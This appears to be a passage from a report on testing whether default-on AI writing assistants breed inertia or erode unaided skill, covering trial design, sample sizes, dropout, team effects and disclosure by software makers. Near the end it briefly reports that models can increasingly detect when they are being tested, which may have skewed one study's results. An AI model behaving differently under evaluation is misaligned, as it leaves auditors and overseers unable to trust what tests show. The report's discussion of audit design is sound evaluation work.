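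The wording of the choice matters, and Allcott and colleagues' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2024) for their search-engine experiment is a good model. They planned to tell participants that changing the setting was up to them. They also promised a reminder after the paid two weeks with Bing, so that nobody would turn down the offer for fear of forgetting to switch back.

The remaining 5 points could have several causes. People who started with the assistant off may never have tried it, so the company could turn it on for them for two weeks and ask again. If 35% then keep it, the "on" group had simply found out earlier that the assistant was useful. To separate learning from habit, the company could borrow another idea from the search plan, in which a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people paid to use Bing. People who judge a tool by experience should like the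 worse version less. A software company can test this without making its product worse by randomising who gets the next model upgrade first. If people with the older model are just as keen to keep the assistant, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

Next, everyone gets twenty minutes to turn a messy email thread into a one-page summary without the assistant. Graders who don't know which group each writer was in mark the results. The company should compare the groups as it originally assigned them, rather than comparing people who used the assistant with people who didn't.

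Finally, the company tells a random half of the remaining users how much time the assistant saves on tasks like theirs, then asks both halves whether they want to keep it on. The company can measure the saving by withholding the assistant at random on some tasks. It should average the results over many users, because one person's data are too noisy. If task times have a standard deviation of about a minute, one user's 20 tasks with the assistant and 20 without give an estimate with a standard error of 19 seconds, more than twice the 7.5 seconds that people saved in Yu and colleagues' short tasks.

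| Gap after everyone chose | Unaided task | After seeing the time saved | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | Groups do equally well | Few change their minds | Inertia |
| Remains | Groups do equally well | Most keep the assistant | People learned that it was useful |
| Remains | Groups do equally well | Many turn it off | People had overestimated the benefit |
| Remains | "On" group does worse | Most keep the assistant | Lost ability, which users may or may not accept |
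| Vanishes | "On" group does worse | Few change their minds | Lost ability without a lasting preference |

In the fourth row, the company still has to tell users about the loss before it can say they endorse the arrangement.

### How many people it takes

To detect the difference between 35% and 30%, the company needs about 1,370 people in each group. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

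Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.35 and 0.30. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or 1,372 per group. To compare all three pairs of groups with a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the company needs about 1,830 per group.

The unaided task requires far more people, because many of those in the "on" group will hardly have used the assistant. Suppose the default raises use by 27 percentage points, the average in Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis, and using the assistant lowers someone's score by 0.2 standard deviations. The groups then differ by only 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 5,400 people per group. If everyone also takes a similar test at the start, and the two scores have a correlation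 of 0.7, about 2,700 per group is enough. If a company tested 1,370 people per group and found no loss of skill, that would be very weak evidence that there was none.

### Dropout, colleagues and slow losses

Dropout can make even a large trial inconclusive. Suppose 10% of each group drop out, and the rest use the assistant at rates of 35% in the "on" group and 30% in the "off" group. If everyone missing from the "on" group had stopped using it and everyone missing from the "off" group had started, the true gap would be −5.5 points. In the opposite case, it would be +14.5. The true gap is probably nearer the middle, but recruiting more people doesn't narrow that range. The software records the setting even when people don't answer a survey, which helps. Dropout is a bigger problem for the unaided task, because people who have come to dread writing alone may be the most likely to skip it.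 An employer could set aside paid time for the task and promise that managers will never see individual scores.

A trial that assigns settings to individual employees would underestimate the assistant's effect on a whole workplace, because one person's setting also affects colleagues. An employee whose assistant is off still receives her colleagues' AI-drafted emails, and may find that nobody updates the team's handbook any more. Assigning whole teams or employers to a setting addresses this, but people who work together tend to behave alike, so each additional colleague adds less information. To compensate, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each team or employer and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between those groups.

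With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.05, each group needs about 1,990 people, or 199 teams, instead of 1,372 people. Assigning whole employers is much harder. In Dillon and colleagues' Copilot trial, the firm someone worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use. With that as a rough value for ρ, a trial of employers with 100 staff each would need about 36,700 people from 367 employers in each group. Choosing larger employers would hardly reduce the number of employers needed, which can't fall much below 357. Few companies other than the biggest software makers have that many business customers to assign.

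Three months is long enough to reveal inertia but probably too short for an experienced writer to lose her skill. Extending the trial wouldn't help, because once everyone has chosen, the groups use the assistant at nearly the same rate and there is little left to compare. The company could instead exempt a random part of each group from the forced choice and test those people again after one and two years. It should include plenty of trainees, because a trainee's failure to learn a skill may show up sooner than an expert's loss of one. Some participants will have changed jobs by then, so dropout would again be a problem.

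### Who could run it

Software makers are best placed to run the trial. They control the default setting, hold the usage records and already test new designs by showing different versions to different users. The Copilot trial at 66 firms shows that they can also run randomised trials with business customers. A maker would have to add the forced choice and the unaided task, and be willing to publish unwelcome results.

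Outsiders can change what people see by paying them to install a browser extension, as both search studies did. Allcott and colleagues planned to pay each participant $25 for two surveys and two months with the extension. At that rate, paying three groups of 1,372 would cost about $103,000, not counting the cost of building the extension and marking the unaided tasks. Some questions need fewer people. In the registration for their Google trial, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) calculated from pilots that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks, presumably because each person searches many times.

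A browser extension can hide suggestions in the web version of a mail program, but not in the desktop version of Word. Many employers also forbid staff to install extensions on work computers. Outside trials will therefore provide better evidence about people working on their own machines than about people in offices.

Large employers can fill part of that gap by staging their rollouts. An employer that plans to switch on an assistant for everyone could randomly choose which teams get it in January and which in July, then compare them in June. The late teams would lose only six months of use. NHS England's Copilot rollout would have been large enough to detect quite small effects. The comparison ends when the last team joins, though, and one employer's results may reflect its training and managers as much as the software.

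### Metrics that mislead

Companies often report monthly active users, the number of people who used a product at least once in a month. This number may include people who clicked on the assistant by accident, and a manager who needs it for performance reviews four months a year would not be counted in the other eight.

Low opt-out rates and low acceptance rates are also poor guides. Users may leave a default on out of inertia, and the assistant may have written much of a text even when the user accepted only a small share of its suggestions.

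Sharma and colleagues used an AI to classify conversations and told it not to count long or frequent use as dependency if the person could still function independently. They also excluded extensive use for coding and research unless the person was emotionally dependent. That exclusion makes sense for a study of personal chats, but an office audit that copied it could miss a programmer who has lost the ability to code.

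*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls for standard measures of reliance and new ones for generative AI, whose output can be more useful to some users than to others. For defaults, a good start would be to measure how many people keep the assistant when asked after a trial period, and how unaided performance differs between randomly assigned groups.

### What makers could publish

For each assistant that is on by default, a maker could publish a short page with the date it changed the setting, who can reverse the change and how many steps that takes. The page could also give the share of users who turned the assistant off, the share who kept it when asked, and the number of times the software prompted users again after they refused. If the maker has run a randomised trial, it could add the results for each group.

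An audit should report its figures separately, not only as an overall grade. ImpactBench's website gives each model an "AI nutrition label" with letter grades, and GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall but an F for promoting learning. A parent choosing a homework tool needs to see the F, and a buyer of office software for trainees probably does too.

Makers would object to the cost, and this is a fair complaint from small companies that may not open 4,000 new accounts in a year. These companies could publish the settings page and leave trials to larger firms. For a maker with millions of users, recording users' choices after three months is cheap, and the main expense is the unaided task.

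They would also cite *trade secrecy*. Rivals can learn from usage figures which features are succeeding, and the details of an experiment may reveal unreleased products. But the trial's main result is a difference between percentages, which doesn't disclose how many customers a company has. Microsoft published percentage increases in Copilot use when they were favorable. Where the underlying data are sensitive, an independent auditor could check them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the comparison.

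The hardest objection to answer is that makers can game an audit. A maker that knows auditors count the clicks needed to turn off a panel can reduce them to one, then bring the panel back a week later. A maker can also train its model on a public benchmark and raise the score without improving how the model treats users. Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to use their benchmark as a target. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out that this had affected their results. Auditors can respond by using ordinary accounts, testing without notice and keeping some of their prompts private.

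A company running a trial could word the final choice to favour "on", pick an easy unaided task or withhold a result it dislikes. Publishing the plan in advance makes this harder. Allcott and colleagues' plan included the tables they intended to publish, filled with simulated data, so that readers could compare the finished paper with the plan. A software maker could do the same, and have someone outside the company word the final choice.
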